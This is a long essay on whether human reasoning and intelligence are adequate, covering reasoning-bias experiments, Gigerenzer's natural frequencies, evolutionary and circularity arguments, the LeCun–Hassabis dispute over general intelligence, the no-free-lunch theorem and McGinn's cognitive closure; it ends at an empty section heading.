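The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied which people make the errors. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they reported that students who gave the standard answer on one reasoning task tended to give it on others, which would not happen if the errors were random slips. They also found that students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, were more likely to give the standard answers on many tasks, including the Linda problem and the abstract selection task.

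These results count against the idea that the experimenters have misunderstood what good reasoning is. *The Rationality Wars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls them a strong argument against attempts to save human rationality. If the textbook answer to the Linda problem were foolish, we would have to explain why students who are better at other kinds of thinking prefer it.

The evidence has limits. On a few tasks, including some that involved combining a test result with the rarity of a disease, Stanovich and West found no such pattern or even the opposite one. SAT scores may also partly measure how well students have learned the rules their teachers approve of, in which case the scores are not fully independent evidence for those rules. And people don't always recognise a better argument. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, and 65 per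 cent were more convinced by the argument for the wrong answer, which was based on resemblance.

Sometimes the experimenters' standard may be the wrong one. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the selection task as a question about the world and not about four cards. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe makes people ill. She would sensibly ask people who have eaten tripe whether they are ill, and people who are ill whether they have eaten tripe. Questioning everyone who feels well, in the hope of finding a tripe eater, would take too long. Her choices correspond to cards A and C, the most common wrong answer. This plausibly explains why people choose those cards, but the instructions asked only about the four cards, so the choice was still a mistake on the task the experimenters set.

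### Problems in a familiar form

The tripe example belongs to a broader defence of human reasoning. The philosopher Rysiew describes a dispute over whether the experiments show that people may be quite irrational or that the standard view of rationality needs revising. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of the second view. He argues that people use quick rules of thumb that suit the environments they live in, a fit he calls ecological rationality. A fielder, for instance, reaches a high ball without calculating its path. He can do this by running so that the angle at which he looks up at the ball stays constant. Judging this rule by whether he could solve the equations of motion would overlook the fact that it gets him to the ball.

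Gigerenzer's most useful evidence is about how the numbers in a problem are presented. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The probability of a positive test is 80 per cent if a woman has cancer and 9.6 per cent if she does not. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Many people, including many doctors, answer somewhere around 70 or 80 per cent. The right answer comes from Bayes' theorem, which divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the probability of testing positive for any reason:

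(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or about 8 per cent.

The same problem is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So about 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is again about 8 per cent. The counts already include the rarity of the disease, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Percentages are a recent invention, but a village healer who kept track of her cases would meet the problem as counts.

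Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers across a set of such problems from 16 to 46 per cent. When Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled later studies in 2017, the averages were lower, at about 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. The format helps, but even with it about three-quarters of people got the answer wrong.

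How this affects the sufficiency claim depends on which tools people have. A patient who reasons better with counts doesn't benefit from that ability when the leaflet is full of percentages. But someone discovered that counts work better, and clinics can rewrite their leaflets. Natural frequencies are a simple tool, like pencil and paper, and they show how much a small change in presentation can improve the same person's reasoning.

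Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Ryan McKay criticise a bolder use of the ecological defence in *Can Evolution Get Us off the Hook?* (2015). They accept that studying the environment can sometimes clear people of a charge of irrationality. But they argue that proponents of the defence often give a person credit that belongs to the process that shaped her. There may be a good evolutionary reason for a habit of thought even when someone who follows it has no good reason for what she believes.

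Manufacturers make smoke alarms oversensitive because a false alarm is a nuisance, while a missed fire can kill. This is sensible design, but an owner who believed her house was on fire every time toast set off the alarm would still be reasoning badly. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa makes the same distinction in a 2000 conference paper. He argues that it can be rational to design an organism that occasionally accepts an improbable idea, even when it is not rational for the organism to accept it.

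### What natural selection can guarantee

Some people think that evolution settles the matter. Animals that reasoned badly would have died out, so the descendants of a long line of survivors must reason well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Stich quotes, claimed that selection "guarantees that organisms either know the elements of logic or become posthumous". Stich sets out the argument in steps:

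1. Natural selection favours ways of reasoning that usually lead to true beliefs, because true beliefs help animals cope with their surroundings.
2. A way of reasoning that usually leads to true beliefs is rational.
3. So natural selection favours rational ways of reasoning.

Against the first premise, Stich describes experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one such episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour, even though the food or water had not caused the illness. Similar experiments had the same result even when the illness came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illnesses among wild rats don't come from distinctive foods either. He has no figures for this, but the possibility is enough for his argument, because selection could favour avoiding such foods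 after an illness even if they were usually not the cause.

Suppose a rat meets 100 foods that taste like something it ate before falling ill, and 5 of them are poisonous. Avoiding a harmless food means missing one meal, and eating a poisonous one does as much damage as missing 100 meals. A rat that avoids all 100 foods misses 95 meals, while one that eats them all suffers as much damage as if it had missed 500. The cautious rat is wrong about 95 of the 100 foods, but it is much more likely to have descendants.

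De Sousa explains that any change that makes an animal less likely to see a pattern that isn't there also makes it more likely to miss a real one. The best balance depends on how harmful each mistake is, so a balance that evolved in one environment may be wrong for another.

This is also the problem with the second premise. Stich describes a toad that learns after a single bad experience to avoid a poisonous kind of millipede. The same toad will keep swallowing lead pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its way of choosing food usually works because it seldom encounters such pellets in a pond. People can also apply a rule, such as the assumption that great events must have great causes, in situations it doesn't suit.

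Many important modern tasks are new in this way. For example, how many children our ancestors had did not depend on how they estimated the risk of a serious accident at a nuclear power station. Such an accident may require several safeguards to fail in turn. If four independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. But experiments found that people judge a whole sequence of events to be more likely than the least likely event in it, which here would mean a probability above one in ten.

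Defenders of the argument could define rational reasoning as whatever natural selection favours. Stich warns against this because it would make the conclusion a tautology and change the subject. The experimenters were testing whether people follow the rules of logic and probability, and did not dispute that people evolved.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants. Even if it produced minds that were excellent at this, that would not establish the sufficiency claim, because people care about more than leaving descendants. They also want to cure diseases of old age, avoid unwanted pregnancies and understand distant galaxies. Evolution supports only a modest expectation that people will be fairly reliable where mistakes regularly killed or seriously harmed their ancestors, such as in judging whether a branch will hold their weight.

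### Checking a faculty by using it

Another weakness of the evolutionary argument is epistemic circularity, which means relying on a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable. We know about natural selection because people collected fossils, compared species and reasoned about what they found, so anyone who uses the theory to show that human reasoning is reliable is already relying on human reasoning.

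This circularity is hard to avoid. Ancient Greek sceptics raised a puzzle that philosophers now call the problem of the criterion. People need a good method to tell which beliefs are true, but to tell whether a method is good, they need to know whether it picks out true beliefs. Each task seems to require finishing the other first. Goodman's answer was to start with both beliefs and methods, and use each to correct the other.

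The American philosopher William Alston studied the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) and later work, using the example of the senses. Someone could try to prove that her eyesight is reliable by listing a thousand occasions when she seemed to see something, such as rain or a bus, and it was there. Alston called this a track-record argument. She knew the rain and the bus were there only by looking, but the argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because "my eyes are reliable" is not one of its premises. Alston argued that it could justify its conclusion, provided that her eyes really are reliable. But a fortune-teller could compile an equally perfect record for her crystal ball by checking each vision against the ball.

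Alston thought that sense perception nevertheless has a kind of support that the crystal ball lacks. People learn through their senses to predict and control what they will perceive next. For example, they expect the kettle to boil, and it does. This support is still circular because they use their senses to check whether the kettle boiled. But unlike the fortune-teller's record, the prediction could have failed.

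Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. But a barrister who cross-examines the man for a day may catch him in a contradiction, even though she too has only his word to go on. Judging human reasoning by human standards is viciously circular when the test would give a favourable result however bad the reasoning was. If the test could have given an unfavourable result, a favourable one is some evidence that the reasoning is good.

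How much we learn when a faculty passes a test depends on how often a bad faculty would pass it. Suppose 95 per cent of reliable witnesses get through a cross-examination without contradicting themselves. If 95 per cent of liars do too, the court learns nothing from a witness's passing. If only 5 per cent of liars do, a reliable witness is 19 times as likely to pass as a liar.

Cohen's argument fails this test, because it could not have counted any intuitions people might have had as a faulty competence. De Sousa finds the same fault in a study of digger wasps by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Dawkins examined whether a wasp defends its burrow according to the effort it has already spent stocking it, when it should go by how much food is inside. According to de Sousa, Dawkins concluded that the wasp was not making this mistake, because "every animal optimizes some value, given certain constraints".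 That principle may be useful to a biologist looking for constraints, but it rules out any finding that a wasp is irrational.

Experiments on reasoning show that people can fail by standards that people made. People devised the rules of probability, chose the questions and marked the answers, and people still failed. Some could also use their own reasoning to recognise their errors. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians a medical version of the Linda problem, and an average of 91 per cent ranked a common symptom together with a rare one as more probable than the rare one alone. When they discussed these errors with another group of 24 physicians who had made them, nobody defended the answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

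A comment below *The Rationality Wars* compares the defenders of human rationality to the maker of the early Pentium processors, some of which got certain divisions wrong because a table inside them contained mistakes. In the comment's imaginary dialogue, the maker insists that the chip's answers can't be wrong because it does exactly what its designers built it to do. Another reader objects that engineers had a published standard for the chip, and that nothing similar exists for rationality.

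But nobody needs the published standard to find the fault. The faulty chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave about 1.33374, when the right answer is about 1.33382. Multiplying the chip's full-precision answer by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835, but it gives about 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. The chip could have done this check itself, because its multiplication worked correctly. If its multiplication had contained a matching error, the check would have passed, and finding the fault would have taken a different chip or someone with pencil and paper.

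## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

A mind could find and correct all its own mistakes and still be suited to only a few kinds of problem. Some AI researchers think that human minds are specialised in this way, and others think that people can learn almost anything. If human intelligence is general, people can expect to cope with new goals about as well as old ones, but if it is specialised, their success with familiar problems is a poor guide to how well they will handle others.

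### LeCun and Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI argued about this in public in December 2025. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, gave his view in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "general intelligence" is supposed to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to search through possible moves.

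Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate, which Hassabis did not claim people can do. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately such systems. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

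The two men agree about most of the facts, including that people play chess imperfectly and that a finite brain can't be equally good at everything. They disagree about whether "general" describes how well people do across all problems or how many problems they could learn to solve.

Losing at a task doesn't show that someone lacks breadth. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many researchers object to LeCun's argument on these grounds and point out that people are generalists compared with calculators. A decathlete may lose the 100 metres to a sprinter and the javelin to a thrower, and still be a better all-round athlete than either.

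### What a brain could learn in principle

A brain only approximates a Turing machine, because a true one would have unlimited memory. Brains are also slow, so people can run many programs only in principle. For example, nobody could follow the chess program by hand fast enough to use it in a game.

A deeper problem is that many things are approximate Turing machines, including a home computer from the 1980s. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone else has to write the program. If being an approximate Turing machine were enough for general intelligence, the computer's intelligence would be as general as a person's.

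Hassabis was talking about learning, which means finding the right program and not just following it. But given unlimited time, a brute-force search can also find programs by trying every possible one, starting with the shortest, and checking each against the data. At a billion programs a second, trying all those 100 bits long (about 12 characters of text) would take about 40 trillion years. People differ from this method because they find some programs quickly, and the argument from Turing machines doesn't explain which ones.

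"Anything computable" is also too strong a claim for any learner that follows a program. Suppose the learner has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A programmer could defeat it with the same trick as the spoiler, by writing a program that runs a copy of the learner and always prints the opposite of its next prediction. The learner would then get every digit wrong, even though a program produces the sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against the idea of a perfect method for learning from experience. The argument barely weakens Hassabis's main point, because nobody needs to predict a sequence designed to defeat them.

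### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that can be explained.

Deutsch compares this ability to other systems that became universal through a small improvement. Roman numerals become longer and need new symbols as numbers grow. In the Indian system that replaced them, a digit's value depends on its position, so ten symbols are enough to write any number. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to invent new explanations and no longer depended on what their genes had equipped them to do.

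His argument that no other being could understand things that are permanently beyond people goes roughly like this:

1. All universal computers can run the same programs, and differ only in speed and memory.
2. People can add to their own speed and memory with paper and computers.
3. So if another being could understand something that people never could, the obstacle would have to be something other than speed or memory.
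4. To believe in such an obstacle is to believe that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as no better than believing in the supernatural.

The last step is the weakest, because something could have an explanation that people are unable to find. A computer that runs nothing but a chess program will never prove a theorem, even though its hardware could run a program that does. Human minds might similarly be stuck with a limited way of searching for explanations. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike the chess program, can criticise and change how they think. The history of science gives him some support. Astronomers worked out from starlight what stars are made of, although this knowledge would have been no use to our ancestors. This shows that people can explain far more than evolution required, but not that they can explain everything.

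Even if Deutsch is right that humans are universal explainers, they may not find an explanation in time to use it. A farmer with an infected wound in 1500 needed an explanation that arrived more than three centuries after his death. Being able to explain something also differs from being able to do it. A programmer can explain exactly how her chess program chooses its moves and still lose to it every time. Deutsch's view therefore supports the sufficiency claim best for a civilisation working towards understanding over centuries, and much less for one person who needs a result within days.

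### Cats, chess and a scrambled eye

The case for specialisation often starts with Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues explain this by evolution, arguing that people find easiest the tasks that mattered most for survival, which are not always the simplest. LeCun made the same point at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that no robot could yet do what a cat can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

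Moravec's paradox is good evidence that the brain is specially equipped for seeing and moving, and that people's sense of how hard a task is can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about how many tasks people can learn. Most teenagers can learn some algebra after years of study, even though their ancestors didn't need it to survive.

Chess is a better test of what people can learn, because millions have tried hard to get good at it. If there are about 30 possible moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 positions, or 810,000. People can examine only a handful of these, so they rely on recognising patterns, and even Magnus Carlsen would lose to a good chess program.

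Hassabis's reply that people invented chess is weaker than it sounds. People invent games that are hard enough to be interesting but easy enough to play, and the games that survive are those that suit their players. His other example, the Boeing 747, is more useful. Engineers can't change how air and gravity behave, so the plane's flight is independent evidence that people can master a problem their ancestors never faced.

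LeCun gave a more unusual argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagined a surgeon cutting them in a baby and reconnecting them in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart. LeCun argued that the child would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual part of the brain mostly connect to others nearby. That part therefore works only for a world in which neighbouring points tend to belong together.

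He is probably right about the child's vision, but people could solve the problem another way. Suppose each fibre responds to light from one spot. Engineers could number the spots in binary, which takes 20 digits for a million spots, and show the eye 20 patterns of light. The first pattern would light every spot whose first digit is 1, the second every spot whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each fibre's record of "on" and "off" would give the number of its spot, and a computer could use these numbers to put the signals back in order. The visual system is specialised, but people can reason about how it works and build a device to get round its limits.

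### Counting what a mind could do

LeCun's most general argument for specialisation is about the number of yes-or-no functions, rules that give a yes or no answer for every possible input.

Suppose a hospital asks each patient 60 yes-or-no questions and then decides whether to operate. Each patient's answers form a 60-bit input, and a complete policy gives a decision for every possible input. With one question, there are two inputs and four policies: always operate, never operate, operate only if the answer is yes, and operate only if it is no. Two questions give four inputs and 16 policies, and three give eight inputs and 256 policies. In general, n questions give 2^n inputs, and each input can have either of two decisions, so there are 2^(2^n) policies.

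For 60 questions, there are 2^60 inputs, or about 1.153 × 10^18, and 2^(2^60) policies.

A brain or machine that someone could describe completely with B bits can follow at most 2^B policies, because there are only 2^B different descriptions, and each one gives at most one policy. If B is 10^15, which allows about ten bits for each of the hundred trillion or so connections in a human brain, the share of policies it could ever follow is at most

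2^(10^15) ÷ 2^(1.153 × 10^18) ≈ 1 ÷ 2^(1.152 × 10^18).

Written out in full, the number at the bottom would have about 350 quadrillion digits. Writing it at one digit a second would take 11 billion years.

LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized", using the example of the million nerve fibres from one eye. He gave the number of possible functions of their signals as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of possible inputs. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which makes his argument stronger.

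### The no-free-lunch theorem

The counting argument limits what a mind can do, and the no-free-lunch theorem also limits what it can learn, however large it is. Goldfeder and colleagues cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version of the theorem to argue that no machine could be truly general. An example with three boxes shows how the theorem works.

Each of three boxes contains either a coin (1) or nothing (0), so there are eight ways to fill them, which are the eight functions from three inputs to {0,1}. A player opens the first two boxes and guesses what is in the third. One player always guesses that the third box matches the second, and another always guesses that it differs.

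| Contents of the three boxes | "Same as the second" | "Different from the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each player is right in four cases out of eight. No method could do better, because whatever the first two boxes contain, one of the two possible arrangements has a coin in the third box and the other doesn't. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this for any finite number of inputs and possible answers. If all functions count equally, a learner can't infer anything about what it hasn't seen from what it has.

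Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when people try to learn from experience which patterns to expect. If every possible series of problems counts equally, a learner can infer nothing about the next problem from earlier ones. They make the same point about evolution with an imaginary population whose members follow every possible rule equally often. Each day, the creatures that respond wrongly to that day's test die. After three days the survivors have passed three tests, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance.

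The result changes if some functions are more likely than others. Suppose whoever fills the boxes likes them to match, so that all three hold coins 35 per cent of the time, all three are empty another 35 per cent, and each of the other six arrangements turns up 5 per cent of the time. The player who guesses "same" is then right 80 per cent of the time, and the one who guesses "different" 20 per cent.

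The theorem therefore does not favour specialists over generalists. A specialist does better than chance only if the problems it is good at come up more often than the rest. If they do, a learner that handles many of the common kinds of problem can also do well. Hassabis accepted the theorem, and he can do so without giving up his claim that human intelligence is general.

### Functions that nobody wants

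The huge numbers in the counting argument come almost entirely from functions with no pattern. For example, the hospital could set its policy by tossing a coin for every possible set of answers and writing down the results. The only way to describe this policy would be to give the whole table, which has more than a billion billion entries. Nearly all possible policies are like this. Fewer than one in 2^100 (about one in a million trillion trillion) has a description even 100 bits shorter than the full table.

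No patient would want the hospital to follow such a policy. No machine could cover all of these functions either. A machine with a thousand times the brain's 10^15 bits still couldn't hold every possible table for 60 questions. For a 17-by-17 picture of black or white squares, the table for a single patternless function would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. If failing to cover these functions makes people specialised, then everything that could exist is specialised, and the word doesn't distinguish people from anything else.

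LeCun has suggested that people may be missing real patterns. His example is a gas, which people describe with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, while treating the movements of its molecules as random heat. Those movements may have a strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. This is possible, but someone who wants a warm room needs only the temperature. A hidden pattern would count against the sufficiency claim only if it helped people get something they want.

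Some patterns of this kind probably exist. A disease might depend on a combination of 60 genes, with a rule too complicated for anyone to guess but regular enough for a better learner to find. Patients would care very much about that rule. In chess, by contrast, the pattern has a short description, because rules that fit on a page determine which positions are winning. People still can't work out the answer for most positions because the calculation is too long. The number of possible functions doesn't show how many useful ones are beyond human reach, so the only way to find out is to look at particular problems.

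### Which tasks count, and how much

Two people can agree about everything a mind can do and still disagree about whether it is general, if they count tasks differently. Suppose a calculator can multiply any two ten-digit numbers. There are about 80 billion billion such pairs, and a person would need years to multiply a million of them. But a person can also hold a conversation, cook dinner and look after a child. The calculator can do far more tasks than the person if each pair counts as a separate task, while the person is far more general if all multiplication counts as one. Most of us prefer the second way of counting, but that preference doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

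*The Relativity of AGI* makes this point formally. It measures generality by choosing a set of tasks, giving each a probability, and averaging a system's performance over them. Without these choices, generality is undefined, so the claim that a system is general is neither true nor false. The paper adds that "human-level" doesn't settle these choices, because people differ widely and do well mainly on tasks their surroundings and culture have prepared them for. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) accepts that general intelligence means achieving a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but denies that it is a single capacity measurable on one scale without arbitrary choices.

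Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence chooses the weights without mentioning people, by giving more weight to simpler functions. Ebtekar and colleagues favour short programs for a similar reason, but they admit that what counts as short depends on the language and on what the reader already has. For example, "Text of Hamlet" is a complete description of the play for someone who owns a copy, but someone who has never heard of it would need the full text.

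Goldfeder and colleagues criticise weighting tasks by how well people do them. They accuse their opponents of "circularly defining generality in human terms, and then asserting humanity as its paradigm". The charge is fair against anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to do what people can do and then cites people as proof that it exists, since people could not fail that test. It does not apply to Hassabis, whose standard is what a Turing machine can compute. His standard has the opposite problem of ignoring the limits that real people have.

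### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

They think such systems will have to specialise, and their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They argue partly that resources are limited. If a trainer divides 1,000 hours equally among ten tasks, each gets 100 hours. If there are a million tasks, each gets 3.6 seconds, and the share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit.

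This assumes that time spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but a child who learns to read gets better at thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when they have something in common, but point out that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. The history of image recognition counts slightly against building in too much specialised knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues describe how networks with only a few assumptions about images beat older programs that used hand-designed features, and were later largely replaced by networks with even weaker assumptions. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a system can need less expert knowledge about proteins and still benefit from concentrating on them.

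Eric Siegel, a former Columbia professor, mostly welcomed the proposal in his Machine Learning Times response, *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He agreed that human skills are particular to our evolutionary history, and he liked "adaptable" because researchers can measure how quickly a system becomes good at a task. But he worried that "superhuman" and "intelligence" would feed the same hype as AGI, and noted that LeCun's new company had just raised a billion dollars.

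Measuring how fast a system learns still requires choosing tasks. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day and a new craft in ten days, and another system does the reverse. If languages and crafts count equally, both take 5.5 days on average. If languages get nine-tenths of the weight, the first system averages 1.9 days and the second 9.1.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the tasks should be "important" or have "utility", which rules out an endless supply of useless ones. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions of these words, and leave the choice to others because they think it makes little difference to their argument. But the choice determines which tasks a system has to learn. Both definitions also depend on what people want, so although Goldfeder and colleagues object to defining generality in human terms, their alternative still relies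 on human interests.

This doesn't make their proposal circular in the way they accuse others of being. People can want something without being able to do it, so they could fail a standard based on what they want. Their proposal includes useful tasks outside the human domain, which implies that people sometimes do fail it. Which tasks fall outside that domain depends on what tools people have. Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an ability that some animals have and people lack, but engineers built sonar because navies wanted to find submarines in dark water.

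## Problems that people may be unable to solve or to state

Sonar lets people find things in the dark as bats do, but people who use it still don't know what echolocation is like for a bat. Some philosophers think people will never grasp certain facts, whatever they build. The British philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the idea of an electron. More time or effort wouldn't help them, because their kind of mind can't form the concept.

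People can fall short in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

| What people lack | What they can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | State the problem | Mathematicians working on Fermat's Last Theorem before the 1990s |
| An understanding of the solution | Use it and check that it works | Patients and doctors who relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain |
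| The ability to recognise a solution | Ask the question | A five-year-old who asks why things fall and sees Einstein's equations |
| The ability to state the problem | Want something that depends on it | The farmer with an infected wound, before anyone knew of bacteria |

A shortfall counts as closure only if it is permanent. The shortfalls in these examples were temporary, since mathematicians proved the theorem and five-year-olds grow up.

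### Rats and prime numbers

The linguist Noam Chomsky had already distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He often illustrated the difference with a rat in a maze based on prime numbers. To reach the food, the rat must turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and left at all the others. It might memorise the first dozen turns. But if the experimenter keeps adding junctions, only an animal with some idea of a prime number can keep finding the food, and no training gives a rat that idea.

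Chomsky thought that every ability brings limits. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also stop it growing wings, and a mind that learns some things easily must be badly suited to others. The no-free-lunch theorem supports a version of this, since a learner that favoured no pattern would learn nothing. Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that human minds are probably bounded, so that there are truths people could never discover.

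It doesn't follow that any of these truths matter to people, or that consciousness is one of them. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) says the biological limits on science don't justify concluding that parts of the world are beyond human understanding. Human genes prevent people from growing wings, for example, but people can still fly in aircraft.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

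McGinn thinks he has found a real mystery, which is how the brain produces conscious experience. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness. McGinn calls it P.
2. People can't find P by looking inward, because they notice their experiences and not how these depend on the brain.
3. They can't find P by looking at the brain, because the senses show them only things in space, and no shape or movement would explain why there is an experience.
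4. Scientists can infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but only to explain what they do see. They can explain everything they see in the brain without mentioning consciousness, so they would never need to infer P.
5. People have no other way to form the concept of P, so they are closed to it.

McGinn supports this with the example of bats. Someone with the full theory of how brains produce experiences would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and so would understand that experience. He thinks people can't understand it, because they can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves.

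McGinn doesn't think that consciousness is especially complicated. It appeared early in evolution, and he suspects that P would look simple to a mind that could grasp it. Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, suggests that not being smart enough for the problem may be the same as being smart in the wrong way. McGinn's argument implies that they are different. He expects that descendants with much bigger brains would still fail if they formed their concepts in the same way. This is also his answer to Deutsch, who doubted that thinkers could differ in anything except speed and memory.

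McGinn's case against finding P in the brain depends heavily on what people can imagine. He asks readers to think of a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the thesis is an intuition rather than a proper argument, as McGinn acknowledges. Many people once found it just as hard to imagine how mere matter could be alive.

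McGinn also treats introspection and the study of the brain as separate methods, while researchers combine them. A volunteer in a scanner can report when she sees a faint image, and the researchers then have to explain why some patterns of brain activity go with seeing it and others don't. Their theory therefore has to include her experience. McGinn could reply that even a complete list of which brain states go with which experiences wouldn't explain why they go together. That may be true, but it's a reason to think the problem is hard, and he set out to show that it is impossible to solve.

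### Questions that people can ask

Dennett made a different objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Monkeys aren't puzzled by questions about electrons, because they can't understand the questions, let alone the answers. People have language, and they understand questions about consciousness well enough to know what puzzles them. Dennett asked for a clear case of an animal or person who is baffled by a question and would still be baffled by the true answer. Without one, he saw no evidence of closure in humans.

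In 1989 McGinn had imagined such a case, a mind that can think only of the kinds of thing it has perceived. It might notice that a sealed gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. Dennett wanted a real example. A man blind from birth may come closest, since he can ask what red looks like and no description seems to tell him. But Dennett would not have accepted this example, because he thought someone who knew every physical fact about colour vision would have nothing left to learn.

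Dennett's point is good evidence that people are better placed than monkeys. But a question that can be asked in ten words may have an answer too long for anyone to take in. His objection also doesn't address problems that people can't state. If such problems exist, they wouldn't puzzle people, just as electrons don't puzzle monkeys.

### What tools can add

*The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes two things that closure might prevent. Representational access is the ability to build an accurate scientific description of something, and imaginative understanding is an immediate, intuitive grasp of that description. For example, physicists can calculate precisely how electrons will spread out after passing through two slits, though nobody can picture what an electron does on the way. An earlier reply to McGinn, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*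 (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017), argued that lacking imaginative understanding does not imply lacking representational access. People could still write down and test a correct theory of consciousness even if it never felt satisfying.

Tools extend what people can describe. The Conversation's *Human intelligence have we reached the limit of knowledge* points out that instruments can detect X-rays and ultrasound, which people's unaided senses can't. Notation, computers and collaboration extend thought in a similar way. Because people can combine these tools in endless ways, *The end of science* argues that McGinn's side should have to show, for every alleged mystery, that no possible combination would bring people any closer to a solution.

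A defender of closure could never rule out every possible combination, even if people really were closed to the answer, because the combinations are endless. Demanding that they do so protects human thought from an unfavourable verdict almost as well as Cohen's argument did. It's more useful to ask what tools have achieved on a particular problem, and how long it took.

Tools can also bring success without understanding. If an experimenter fits a lamp that lights up at every prime-numbered junction, the rat can learn to turn right at the light and get the food every time without knowing anything about prime numbers. People, unlike the rat, have built their own tools, but some of those tools now produce solutions that their makers can't follow.

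### How people could discover their own limits

The experimenter knows that the rat is closed to prime numbers because she knows the rule and can watch the rat fail to learn it. Nobody has been able to test people this way, so they have mostly had to judge from their own failures. McGinn admits that a long history of failure is suggestive but hardly conclusive. If a problem people are closed to is certain to defeat them for a century, and nine out of ten problems that are merely very hard do the same, then a century of failure multiplies the odds of closure by only about 1.1.

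The evidence for closure would be stronger if people kept failing after they had the answer. Suppose a machine solved a whole class of problems and people could check that its solutions worked. If experts then studied the solutions for decades, with every tool available, and still couldn't explain them or solve a new problem of the same kind, closure would become a serious possibility.

This test works only if people can recognise a correct solution. If they can't, they won't be able to tell a true theory from fluent nonsense. There would be even less evidence of problems that people can't state. At most, people might notice that a machine kept getting results they wanted by steps whose purpose nobody could describe.

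### Proofs that nobody can read through

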